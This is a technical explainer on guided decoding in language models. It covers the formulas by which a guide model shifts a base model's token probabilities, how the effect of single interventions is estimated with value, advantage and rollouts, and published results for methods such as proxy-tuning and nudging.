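# Telling Helpful from Harmful Guidance in Language Model Decoding

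## How guidance changes the next token

Guided decoding techniques change what a language model writes as it writes, without altering the model's weights. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and before each piece it computes a probability for every candidate. Guidance shifts those probabilities or overrides the choice that follows from them. The model that writes the text is called the base model, and the guide is whatever supplies the guidance, such as a second language model, a model that scores text, or a table of numbers. Developers use these methods to make a raw model follow instructions, to keep toxic language out of its answers, or to hit a reading level. Fine-tuning a large model for each purpose is expensive, and outsiders can't do it when the owner keeps the weights private.

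A guide is often a smaller and weaker model than the one it corrects, so it can worsen an answer as easily as improve it. An intervention is one position at which guidance changes the next-token probabilities or replaces the token. It is harmful if it lowers the answer's expected final score on a stated measure, such as the share of maths problems solved, whether or not the text is dangerous. Which interventions help depends partly on the formula used to apply the guidance, because the same guide can overturn the base model's choice under one formula but not under another.

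### How a language model writes

A token is a chunk of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and different model families cut it differently. Where the cuts fall can strongly affect the model's predictions. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OLMo2-1B, a small open model whose vocabulary has " world" as a single token. After "Hello", the model gives " world" a probability of about 0.03. If the prompt is "Hello wor", the model gives the missing "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, because the word was never split there in the model's training data.

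At each position the model reads the prefix, meaning the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) includes a word problem in which 39 girls and four boys try out for a basketball team, 26 get called back, and the question is how many didn't make the cut. The right answer is 17, but the base model Llama-2-70b, without guidance, answered 21. Suppose the answer could begin with only three tokens, "21", "So" and "17", with invented logits of 2.00, 1.49 and 1.08. Their exponentials are 7.39, 4.44 and 2.94, which sum to 14.77, so the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

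Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, here "21". Sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so three answers in ten would start with "So". A temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the three probabilities to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and a temperature above 1 flattens them. Each greedy choice is best only for that step. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that greedy decoding can miss a very probable continuation that follows a less probable token.

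The chosen token becomes part of the prefix, and the model computes the next logits from the longer text. Changing a single token can therefore alter everything after it, for better or worse. For example, opening an answer with "So" rather than "21" leaves the model room to work through the sum before committing to a result.

### Measuring certainty and change

Top-1 probability is the probability of the most likely token, 0.50 in the example. It ignores how the rest is spread. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

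H(P) = −Σ P(v) ln P(v)

For the example this gives 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609, or about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The maximum for three tokens is 1.10, so the base model's distribution is close to uniform. Entropy can change even when the top-1 probability doesn't. If the probabilities were 0.50, 0.50 and 0, the entropy would drop to 0.69.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution Q has moved from another, P:

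KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(v) ln [Q(v) / P(v)]

Suppose a small tuned model, reading the same prefix, gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. Its divergence from the base model is 0.25 ln(0.25/0.50) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.30) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.20), which is about 0.20. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the two models in the formula gives a slightly different figure, 0.196 instead of 0.1995, and the gap can be large in less balanced cases.

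### Four formulas, one guide

That small tuned model can now act as the guide. It gives "So", the opening that leads to worked steps, a higher probability than "21". Whether this changes the base model's choice of "21" depends on how the calculation uses the guide's probabilities.

**Adding a bias.** The simplest guidance adds a fixed number to the logits of chosen tokens:

z′_v = z_v + b_v

In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) build their table of favoured tokens by comparing how often each token occurs in text with the wanted property, such as simple English, and in text without it. At each step they look only at the base model's most plausible candidates and add a constant to the highest-scoring few. In their reading-level test with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy peaked at a constant of 1.5 and declined with stronger bias. If the guide's top token, "So",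 goes into such a table with a bias of 1.5, its weight grows by a factor of e^1.5, about 4.5. Its probability becomes 0.66, and it replaces "21" as the most likely token.

**Adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert.** Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two auxiliary models, one trained on text with the desired quality and one on text without it, and add the difference of their logits to the base model's:

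P′ = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)), or equivalently P′(v) ∝ P(v) × [P⁺(v) / P⁻(v)]^α

The subtraction cancels whatever the two small models have in common and leaves only the effect of the training that separates them. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies this to instruction-following under the name proxy-tuning. The expert is a small tuned model, the anti-expert is the same model before tuning, and the adjustable strength α is set to 1.

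Suppose the guide's untuned twin gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15. The twin already favours "So", and tuning raised that token's probability only slightly. The ratio for "So" is 0.60/0.55, or 1.09, and for "21" it is 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by the ratios and renormalising gives 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21. The base model still writes "21", although the guide on its own would have written "So".

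**Tilting by a score.** Here each token gets a score r, and the base probability is multiplied by the exponential of the scaled score:

P′(v) ∝ P(v) × exp(w r(v))

The score usually comes from a reward model, which is trained to rate text, or from an estimate of value, the expected final score if the base model continues from that point. A language model can also provide the score. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the log-probabilities of a small trained model, which amounts to multiplying the base distribution by the small model's probabilities raised to a power. With the example's guide, "21" is still the most likely token at w = 0.5 (0.45 against 0.42 for "So"), but "So" is the most likely at w = 1 (0.54 against 0.37 for "21").

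Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the exponential for complete responses. They show that the distribution that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model is the base distribution multiplied by exp(r/β). A small β permits a large departure from the base model. Applying this result token by token is an approximation, because an exact next-token rule would have to average over every possible continuation, which is intractable. Chittepu and colleagues call their token-level version a heuristic for this reason.

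**Replacing the token.** The guide can also write the token itself. In Fei and colleagues' method the base model proposes text until its top-1 probability falls below a threshold; the guide then supplies one word and the base model resumes. If the guide takes over at the example position, the answer opens with "So", whatever probability the base model gave it. (With the threshold of 0.4 that they used for Llama-2, a top-1 probability of 0.50 would have kept the guide out.)

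| Guidance | "21" | "So" | "17" | Greedy choice | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | "21" | 0 |
| Bias of 1.5 on "So" | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.10 | "So" | 0.27 |
| Expert minus anti-expert, α = 1 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.21 | "21" | 0.007 |
| Expert minus anti-expert, α = 2 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.22 | "So" | 0.03 |
| Tilt, w = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.14 | "21" | 0.03 |
| Tilt, w = 1 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.09 | "So" | 0.13 |
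| Replacement | 0 | 1 | 0 | "So" | 1.20 |

Bias, contrast and tilt all add a number to a token's logit, which multiplies the token's probability. Their formulas differ only in where that number comes from. For "So" to overtake "21", the number added to its logit must exceed the number added for "21" by more than ln(0.50/0.30), about 0.51. Replacement does not depend on this margin, so it overrides a nearly certain base model as readily as an uncertain one, unless a rule determines when the guide can intervene.

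The KL column poorly predicts whether guidance changes the greedy token. The contrast at α = 2 and the tilt at w = 0.5 move the distribution about equally far, but only the contrast changes the greedy token. Under sampling, the effect is gradual. Even the weak contrast lowers the probability of "21" from 0.50 to 0.44, so guidance has some effect at nearly every position, whether or not the output changes.

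### Strength and unlikely tokens

Whether guidance helps can depend on the size of the multiplier. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) run one model under two system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), one custom and one default, and amplify the difference in logits by a multiplier, α. On a test of obedience to checkable instructions, such as length limits, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 66.9% under the strict measure without amplification. With guidance in the same direction, it scored 68.0% at α = 1 and 61.0% at α = 2.

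Guidance can also wrongly promote tokens to which the base model gives almost no probability. If the expert gives a token 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.00002, the ratio is 1,000, enough to lift a base probability of 0.001 to the top. The DExperts method of Liu and colleagues therefore discards the tail of the base distribution before applying guidance. But a filter like this can also block wanted changes. When the proxy-tuning experiments of Liu and colleagues used an expert trained on the house style of a maths dataset, over 99.7% of the large model's answers put the result after four hash signs, as the dataset does. The base model was very unlikely to write those signs, so a strict filter could have removed them.

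Expert-minus-anti-expert guidance can substantially improve large models. With a 7-billion-parameter pair as guide, Llama 2 70B went from 9.6% to 32.0% on grade-school maths problems, though the directly tuned 70B model reached 51.8%. On a set of programming problems, guidance raised the 13B model's score from 33.7% to 65.7%, but the 7B code expert alone solved 68.9%, so the user would have done better without the larger model.

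### What "without retraining" means

All these methods leave the base model's weights unchanged, but papers use "training-free" and "without retraining" loosely to describe three quite different situations.

Some guidance methods require no training. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines "training-free" methods as those that use no gradient-based optimisation of the model or any auxiliary part. The word counts of An and colleagues and the paired prompts of Dong and colleagues both qualify, although the word counts require labelled text.

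In other cases, someone trains a small add-on while the base model stays frozen. The DExperts guides, for example, are versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments. Training on about 650 comments for three minutes on one graphics processor was enough to bring toxicity down to roughly the level of the best rival method. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) trains a small probe on the internal states of a frozen diffusion language model, a type that refines a whole passage instead of writing token by token. Even small add-ons require training, and *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) objects that learning a value function undermines the training-free premise.

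The user can also borrow a guide that someone else has already trained, as in proxy-tuning with an off-the-shelf chat model and the method of Fei and colleagues. The user then computes no gradients, but a suitable guide may not exist for a specialised field. The guide also has only the skills its makers trained into it.

### What access each form needs

Bias, contrast and tilting all require the base model's logits, or at least its probabilities for the most likely tokens. Si and colleagues therefore class these methods as suited to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Partial access has sometimes been enough. In 2021, OpenAI's interface returned the 100 most probable tokens at each step, and applying DExperts to that list cut the average maximum toxicity of GPT-3 Ada from 0.525 to 0.293. In 2024, proxy-tuning used only the top five tokens from GPT-3.5 and improved its answers about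 recent events.

Contrast also requires the models to share a vocabulary, because it adds their logits token by token. *ThinkOmni* (2026) describes this as guidance within a model family. Hayase and colleagues avoid the requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, a unit that all text shares. When they guided Llama 3.1 8B with a tuned and an untuned OLMo2-1B, accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 55.3% to 76.6%. The small tuned model scored 51.9% on its own, so the combination beat both it and Llama alone.

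Replacement passes text between models, so their tokenizers need not match. Fei and colleagues pass whole words to avoid splitting them awkwardly. The base model only has to continue from a prefix that another model has partly written. Their rule for when to replace needs the top-1 probability, so text alone is enough only if the decision to intervene is based on something else.

None of the four formulas needs the base model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its logits. Some guides do read those states, and activation steering, a related technique, edits them directly. People who see only a model's text or probabilities can't use such guides or activation steering.

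## What makes a single intervention helpful or harmful

The effect of an intervention is the expected final score after the guide's token minus the expected final score had the base model chosen the token at that position. The finished answer can't show this counterfactual difference, because a wrong answer might have been wrong without the intervention and a right one might have been right despite it.

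### Value and advantage

The value of a prefix s is the expected final score if the base model writes the rest of the answer:

V(s) = E[final score | the base model continues from s]

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the value is the probability that the base model will finish correctly. The advantage of a token v is the change in value when that token joins the prefix:

A(s, v) = V(s + v) − V(s)

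V(s) is an average over the tokens the base model might write next: V(s) = Σ P(v) V(s + v). The advantage therefore measures how much better or worse a token is than the base model's average choice at that position.

In the basketball problem of the previous section, the base model gave the openings "21", "So" and "17" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Suppose that an answer opening with "21" is always wrong, one opening with "So" is right 60% of the time, and one opening with "17" is always right. The value before the choice is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.38. Subtracting this from each opening's chance of being right gives advantages of −0.38 for "21", +0.22 for "So" and +0.62 for "17". Their average, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is zero. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, point out that this holds at every position,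 by the law of total probability.

If the system would have picked this token greedily, "So" should be compared with "21" alone, and the gain is 0.60 instead of 0.22.

When guidance shifts the probabilities without dictating the token, its effect at a position is the average advantage under the new distribution P′:

A(s; P′) = Σ P′(v) V(s + v) − V(s)

With the invented values above, the bias of 1.5 on "So" gains 0.11, the expert-minus-anti-expert contrast at α = 1 gains 0.04, and the tilt at w = 1 gains 0.03. The tilt moves the distribution much further than the contrast does, but it takes probability away from "17", the best token, as well as from "21".

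A high value after an intervention is weak evidence that the intervention helped. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give an example with two partial solutions to a maths problem. The next step in the more promising solution lowers its chance of success by 0.05, while a possible next step in the other raises its chance by 0.20. A search that keeps the continuations with the highest value keeps the harmful step, because the solution it extends was already promising, and drops the helpful one.

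### How single effects add up

Let s₀ be the prompt, let v₁ to v_T be the tokens of a guided answer, and let s_t be the prefix after t tokens. Once the answer is complete the base model has nothing left to write, so V(s_T) is simply the final score. The difference between that score and the value of the prompt is the sum of the changes along the way, since every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

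final score − V(s₀) = [V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + … + [V(s_T) − V(s_{T−1})] = Σ_t A(s_{t−1}, v_t)

V(s₀) is also the base model's expected score without guidance. Averaging both sides over many guided runs gives the performance-difference identity:

J(guided) − J(base) = E_guided[Σ_t A(s_{t−1}, v_t)]

Here J is the expected final score from the prompt. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the result to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the same cancelling sum for problems in which rewards arrive along the way and later ones count for less.

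Where guidance does not intervene, the token comes from the base model's distribution P, so its expected advantage given the prefix is zero. The average gain or loss from guidance is therefore the expected sum of the advantages at the interventions. In any single answer, the base model's own tokens can still raise or lower the value a lot, and these changes average out only over many runs.

Suppose the base model alone solves 60% of a set of problems, and guidance intervenes three times in each answer, with average effects on the solve rate of +0.15, −0.05 and −0.20. The effects sum to −0.10, so the guided system solves 50%. Stopping guidance after the first intervention would have given 75%, and stopping after the second would have given 70%. The result of skipping only the second is harder to predict, because the −0.20 is an average over prefixes that contain the second intervention, and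 the third might do more or less damage without it.

The identity uses the prefixes that the guided run visits. A developer might instead try the guide's tokens at positions in answers that the base model wrote alone. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) shows that this substitution is accurate to first order, so it works for slight changes to the distribution but can fail for large ones. Early interventions lead to prefixes that the base model would rarely reach, where the guide may behave differently. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives an exact version for prefixes from the base model's own runs, but it requires valuing each token as if the guided system, not the base model, wrote the rest of the answer.

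The averages also have to include failed answers. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that among answers that end correctly, the value rises or stays level on average with every token. So even the base model's unguided tokens look helpful if only correct answers are counted.

### Estimating an effect with rollouts

The exact value would require averaging over every possible continuation. In practice, researchers sample some. They let the base model finish the answer N times from the prefix that ends in the guide's token and N times from the prefix that ends in the base model's token, score all the answers, and subtract one average from the other. For a score of 0 or 1, with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is:

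SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/N + p₂(1 − p₂)/N]

Near a 50% success rate, the standard error is √(0.5/N) for N rollouts from each of the two prefixes, so a standard error of 0.05 takes 200 rollouts per prefix. Near 90%, it takes 72. Testing the three interventions in the example at 200 rollouts per prefix means generating 1,200 continuations for one answer. The result would not settle whether the second intervention did harm, because its effect of −0.05 is no bigger than the standard error. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

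Success rates estimated from only a few rollouts are easily misleading. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, calculates that a prefix with a true success rate of 0.5 has a 0.31 probability of producing at least three successes in four rollouts. Bulut had labelled prefixes from four rollouts each, and ran four more for the 148 that had given one, two or three successes. Of these, 55 turned out mostly to fail and 38 mostly to succeed. The other 55 had three to five successes out of eight, so middling success rates, where the noise is worst, are evidently common.

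Schulman and colleagues reduce the noise by using the same random numbers for the rollouts that follow each alternative, so that luck affects the alternatives alike. They developed this method for simulated robots and video games. It probably helps less with text, because two continuations can soon have little in common.

Estimating only a guide's average effect takes less computation. A few rollouts at each of 1,000 positions may be enough, because the errors largely cancel, but they can't show which of the 1,000 interventions did the damage. Finding those takes more rollouts at each position. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 64 at each position evaluated, in one answer per problem, for seven models and 230 maths problems. This took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about two and a half hours per answer, even though the evaluation stopped early whenever the success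 rate had stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row. That is too slow to do while a user waits, so researchers use rollouts to label tokens afterwards or to train value models that predict the result.

### Studies that label tokens

Microsoft used rollouts to make training data for its Phi-4 model, in a procedure that the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls pivotal token search. The procedure starts from a complete answer and estimates the chance of success at the beginning and end of a stretch of text, using an answer key or a set of software tests to check whether each rollout succeeds. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, the procedure splits the stretch and repeats the comparison on each part, until it isolates single tokens that sharply change the chance of success. This takes far fewer rollouts than testing every position. Microsoft kept only questions that the model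 solved between 20% and 80% of the time, since very easy and very hard questions contain few pivotal tokens.

In the report's main example, GPT-4o has a 31% chance of solving a competition problem, and the chart draws on 529 completions after each token. The word "negative" moves the solution from likely failure to likely success, although GPT-4o gave it a probability of 0.31 and preferred "product" at 0.66. A later token with a probability of 0.12 puts the solution at risk again, yet many tokens with even lower probabilities barely change the chance of success. Pivotal tokens, which change that chance sharply, are often not mistakes. In another example, two ways of clearing fractions from an equation are equally valid, but the model is more likely to finish correctly after one of them.

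Ko and colleagues looked specifically for harmful tokens. They define a cliff token as one at which the estimated success rate falls by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. In one answer by Llama-3.1-8B, the cliff token is an extra "7" in the factorisation of 1,092, after which most continuations go wrong. To check the labels, they took failed answers and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. On grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 60% of the continuations from before the token and 23% of those from after it, so the average advantage of these tokens was −0.37. Because the continuations were new, chance in the original rollouts can't explain the gap.

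Some individual labels are still doubtful. Ko and colleagues call a cliff deterministic if the token was the model's top choice and the entropy was very low, which implies a probability above 0.99. These make up 47.9% of Qwen3-8B's cliffs. But a token with a probability of 0.99 already accounts for nearly all of V(s). If the rollouts sample from the same distribution, adding that token can't lower the true success rate by more than 0.01, let alone 0.1. Noise is the most likely explanation. Near a 50% success rate, 64 rollouts would produce a false cliff at about three positions in a thousand, and a long answer has thousands of positions.

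The same arithmetic applies to guidance. When a base model is nearly certain to choose a bad token, that token's advantage is close to zero because the value was already low, but the guide's alternative can have a large advantage. If the near-certain token leads to success 10% of the time and the alternative 80%, the alternative's advantage is +0.69. A low probability also doesn't identify the tokens that matter. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) finds almost no correlation between a token's probability and its chance of being a turning point, with more probable tokens slightly more likely to be turning points.

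Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, needed to label millions of tokens, too many to run hundreds of rollouts for each. In their system, a 1.5-billion-parameter model (the base) writes most of an answer, and a 32-billion-parameter model (the guide) writes selected tokens. To find the tokens worth replacing, they start from an answer by the large model and record what the small model would have written at each position. If the two models agree, the token is labelled identical. If they differ, the large model continues from the small model's token to the end of the sentence, and a third model compares the result with the original sentence. The difference is labelled neutral if it leaves the reasoning intact, such as "let us" for "let's", and divergent if it changes the meaning, logic or conclusion.

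| Type of question | Tokens labelled | Models differ | Divergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 2.9 million | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 3.2 million | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 1.4 million | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 7.6 million | 10.8% | 4.9% |

More than half of the differences were therefore neutral, and replacing those tokens would have used computing time for no benefit. Labelling took about 2.3 days on eight graphics processors. Fu and colleagues then trained a router, the small network that decides when to call the large model, on the tokens labelled divergent. It scored 55% on problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. When trained to catch every difference, it scored 40% and called the large model slightly more often.

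A divergent label is weaker evidence than an advantage. It shows that the small model's token changed the meaning of a sentence, but not whether the final answer got better or worse. The method treats the large model's path as correct, so a small-model token that improved on it would also be labeled divergent.

### Who continues after the token

Value is defined with the base model writing the rest of the answer. If another model writes it instead, the judgment of whether a step helps or harms can change completely. Setlur and colleagues describe a base model that produces one correct and one incorrect step. Both steps have an advantage of zero if a strong model continues, because it succeeds from either, or if a very weak model continues, because it fails from either. The advantages differ only when the continuing model can finish from the correct step but not from the incorrect one. Setlur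 and colleagues find that such a model may even be weaker than the base model.

Fu and colleagues generate their continuations with the large model, so they label a small-model token neutral if the large model can recover from it. In operation, the small model writes most of what follows and may not recover as well, so the labels could miss some harm. The router can, however, call the large model again when later tokens go wrong. In a direct test of the labelling rule, a mixed system correctly answered 16 of 17 AIME questions that the large model had solved alone, which suggests that the labelling error is small for this pair of models.

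The instructions to the receiving model matter too. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) passes partial reasoning from one model to another. On AIME and a set of logic puzzles, a receiving model that had to answer at once did poorly until it had most of the reasoning. It often made better use of partial reasoning when it could continue thinking before answering.

Length limits have a similar effect. Bulut cut reasoning off at various points and gave the model 1,024 more tokens to finish. The model suddenly began to succeed from certain prefixes, which seemed to contain a breakthrough. But when he raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, it solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of its reasoning. The shorter prefixes had failed because the remaining work didn't fit. Of 178 combinations of problem and model, only one had a prefix that met his test for adding value beyond a fresh start with the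 same total budget. He studied two small models, so the proportion may not carry over to larger ones. An intervention that merely shortens the answer can likewise look very helpful under a tight limit but make no difference under a generous one.

Base continuation, run with the finished system's temperature and length limit, is the right choice for deciding whether the guide should step in once and then withdraw. If the guide will stay active, it may undo the harm it causes or add to it, and rollouts from the base model alone can't show which.

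### Which score counts

In the basketball example, "17" has the highest advantage because the score depends only on the final number. If the score also requires correct working, an answer that opens with a bare "17" scores zero. With the other assumptions unchanged, the value before the choice falls to 0.18. The advantage of "17" drops from +0.62 to −0.18, and that of "So" rises to +0.42.

Models give correct final answers without supporting working often enough to matter. Bachmann and colleagues found that 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct answers to AIME problems showed a sudden late jump in the success rate after a long flat stretch, and they attribute nearly all such jumps to guessing. When answers are scored by their final number, the token that begins a lucky guess gets a large positive advantage.

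A single token can raise safety and lower accuracy. Suppose a user asks about combining two medicines, and the base model's answer would be accurate 70% of the time and safe 90% of the time. The guide opens the answer with "Sorry", after which the base model always refuses. Expected safety rises by 0.10 and expected accuracy falls by 0.70. A combined score would count "Sorry" as helpful only if it weighted safety more than seven times as heavily as accuracy. Rollouts can measure both effects, but whoever designs the combined score has to choose the weights.

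Even when accuracy is the only measure, the same intervention can help on some questions and hurt on others. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) edit a model's internal state only at the first generation step, which makes the model reason before answering. The edit raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 8.4% to 74.0% on grade-school maths but lowered it from 30.8% to 21.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's GPQA score by three points but lengthened the average answer from 2 tokens to 47. If the score deducted a tenth of a point for each token, that gain would become a loss of one and a half points.

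### One token or a run of tokens

Suppose the guide would write a two-token phrase. If it supplies only the first token, the base model tends to continue badly, and the effect is −0.10. Supplying the second token as well adds 0.25, so the whole phrase has an effect of 0.15. A gate that evaluates each token separately, assuming the base model writes the rest, rejects the first token and never evaluates the second. The method of Fei and colleagues has the guide supply whole words, which avoids the problem within a word but not across the words of a sentence.

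Values do move up and down like this. Bachmann and colleagues found that the value rose more or less steadily in only 15% to 45% of correct AIME answers, depending on the model. When they built answers chunk by chunk, sampling several candidates each time and keeping the one with the highest estimated value, progress was much smoother. Longer stretches of help can also be powerful. As little as the first 20% of a stronger model's reasoning let a weaker model solve problems it had previously failed, although perhaps no single token in that stretch had a large effect.

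Judging a run as a unit has the opposite weakness, because effects within it can cancel. If one token raises the success rate by 0.30 and a later one lowers it by the same amount, the rate is the same at both ends of the run, and pivotal token search stops without finding either token. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the success rate moves almost steadily in one direction.

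A later recovery doesn't make an earlier token harmless. In an answer by Qwen3-4B that Ko and colleagues traced, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one cliff and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. The 0.34 includes the chance that the model will catch the error, so the first cliff lowered the chance of a correct answer by 0.35, even though this answer ended correctly. Of the 358 answers with at least one cliff, 32.4% still ended correctly.

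*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares complete runs of an agent, a model that works through a task in several actions, with and without intervention. A recovery is a task that fails without intervention and succeeds with it, and a disruption is the reverse. With Qwen-3-8B on a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, interventions caused 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions. But 78% of the tasks had three or more interventions, so these counts don't show which ones were harmful. Chance can also produce a recovery or disruption when the model samples its output. For example, two independent unguided runs with a 50% success rate would show a "disruption" a quarter of the time.

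## When a small aligned model guides a larger one

Fei and colleagues call a model aligned if developers have tuned it to follow instructions. In their method, nudging, a small aligned model writes a word wherever a large base model is unsure of its next token. The method doesn't check whether that word is any good. Nudging raised average scores a lot in 2024, but newer work shows that it lowers scores for some pairs of models, and these tend to be the pairs in which the small model steps in most often.

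### Finding the positions

Instruction tuning changes a model's predictions sharply at only a small share of positions, many of them at words that set the tone or format of an answer. Fei and colleagues wanted to find these positions without a tuned version of the large model. They had large tuned models answer 200 questions from each of three test sets. They called a position in those answers alignment-related if the tuned model's top token was outside the untuned base model's top three.

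The base model's top-1 probability predicted these positions well. In the main example, Llama-2-70b on grade-school maths, a threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of the alignment-related positions while flagging only 11% of all positions. Where the top-1 probability was below 0.1, the two models disagreed more than 90% of the time.

Disagreement isn't necessarily harmful, though. The positions also came from answers that a tuned model wrote alone, but when one model guides another, the prefix contains text from both.

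The method also assumes that a small tuned model can stand in for a large one. For Llama-2 on maths, the large tuned model's top token was among the small one's top three at 83% of alignment-related positions, compared with 38% for OLMo.

### The algorithm

Nudging has one main setting, the threshold γ, and repeats the following steps:

1. The base model computes its next-token probabilities. If the top-1 probability is at least γ, its top token joins the answer and the step repeats.
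2. If the top-1 probability is below γ, the guide reads the question in its own chat format, together with the answer so far, and writes up to 16 tokens.
3. If the guide ends the answer within those tokens, all of them join the answer and generation stops.
4. Otherwise only the guide's first word joins the answer, and the base model resumes from there.

In the basketball problem, the guide (Llama-2-13b-chat) opened with "Sure, I'd" and later supplied "So, let's". The base model then worked through the sum and reached 17. Taking a whole word from the guide matters because when the guide supplied only the token "Sure" on maths problems, Llama-2 tended to complete it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer.

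In step 3, the guide determines when the answer ends. The printed algorithm otherwise stops only at the limit of 512 tokens, although the implementation also stops if the guide proposes the same word three times in a row.

### Gains and losses in 2024

Fei and colleagues tested three model families on eleven benchmarks. They set γ to 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the others because those values gave the best results, so the scores may be slightly inflated.

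| Base model and guide | Base alone | Guide alone | Nudging | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b, 7b-chat | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27b, 2b-it | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-7b, 1b-it | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In most cases the guide wrote only about 10% of the tokens. The most striking result was on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. Gemma's base model solved 6.7% of these and the guide 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%. On a smaller sample, nudging also beat proxy-tuning by about five to ten points on average in each model family.

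Some of the improvement on maths probably comes from stopping at the right time. In the printed examples, Llama-2-70b often answers the question, then invents and answers new ones. The scoring rule for maths takes the last number in the response, so a correct answer followed by an invented problem can count as wrong.

The averages hide some losses. Of the 33 combinations of family and benchmark, nudging scored below the base model in four and below the better of the two models in seven. Most of these losses are small, such as Llama-2's drop from 78.3 to 75.9 on a set of science questions. The exception is OLMo-7b on date understanding, where the base model scored 15.2 and the nudged system 6.0. The guide alone scored 4.3, so a few inserted words took away most of the base model's advantage over a model a seventh of its size. The tuned OLMo-7b scored 9.8, which suggests that instruction tuning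 itself somewhat lowers performance on this task.

A single word from the small model can be enough to make the larger model's answer worse. When asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y, Gemma's base model tried, with "young, youthful, and yippee". The nudged version wrote "You are a helpful assistant.", which ignores the request.

A broader problem appeared with Llama 3. Nudging the 70B base model with the 8B tuned model raised its grade-school maths score from 39.7 to 68.5, but the 8B model scored 73.3 alone. The 8B model also did better alone on several other benchmarks, as the guide had with proxy-tuning on programming problems. Fei and colleagues attribute the Llama 3 results to its tuning, which strengthened maths and coding skills as well as style.

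Later work still uses the low-confidence trigger. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), for instance, combines it with a reward model's gradients instead of a guide model's words.

### Nine pairs of newer models

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, ran nudging on newer models to find out when it fails. They also present BlendIn, a method that mixes the two models' probabilities instead of replacing the token. For the nudging tests, they paired each of three small guides (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-1.7B) with each of three larger base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B). They tested all nine pairs on six benchmarks covering maths, knowledge, truthfulness and safety, with a threshold of 0.4.

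The same base model could do well with one guide and badly with another. On 100 grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 11% alone, 59% with the Gemma guide and only 27% with the Qwen guide. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, every guide lowered the base model's score, from 0.58 alone to 0.51 with the Llama guide, 0.48 with the Qwen guide and 0.45 with the Gemma guide. Even a guide from the same family could do harm, as the Qwen guide lowered the Qwen base model's score on all six benchmarks.

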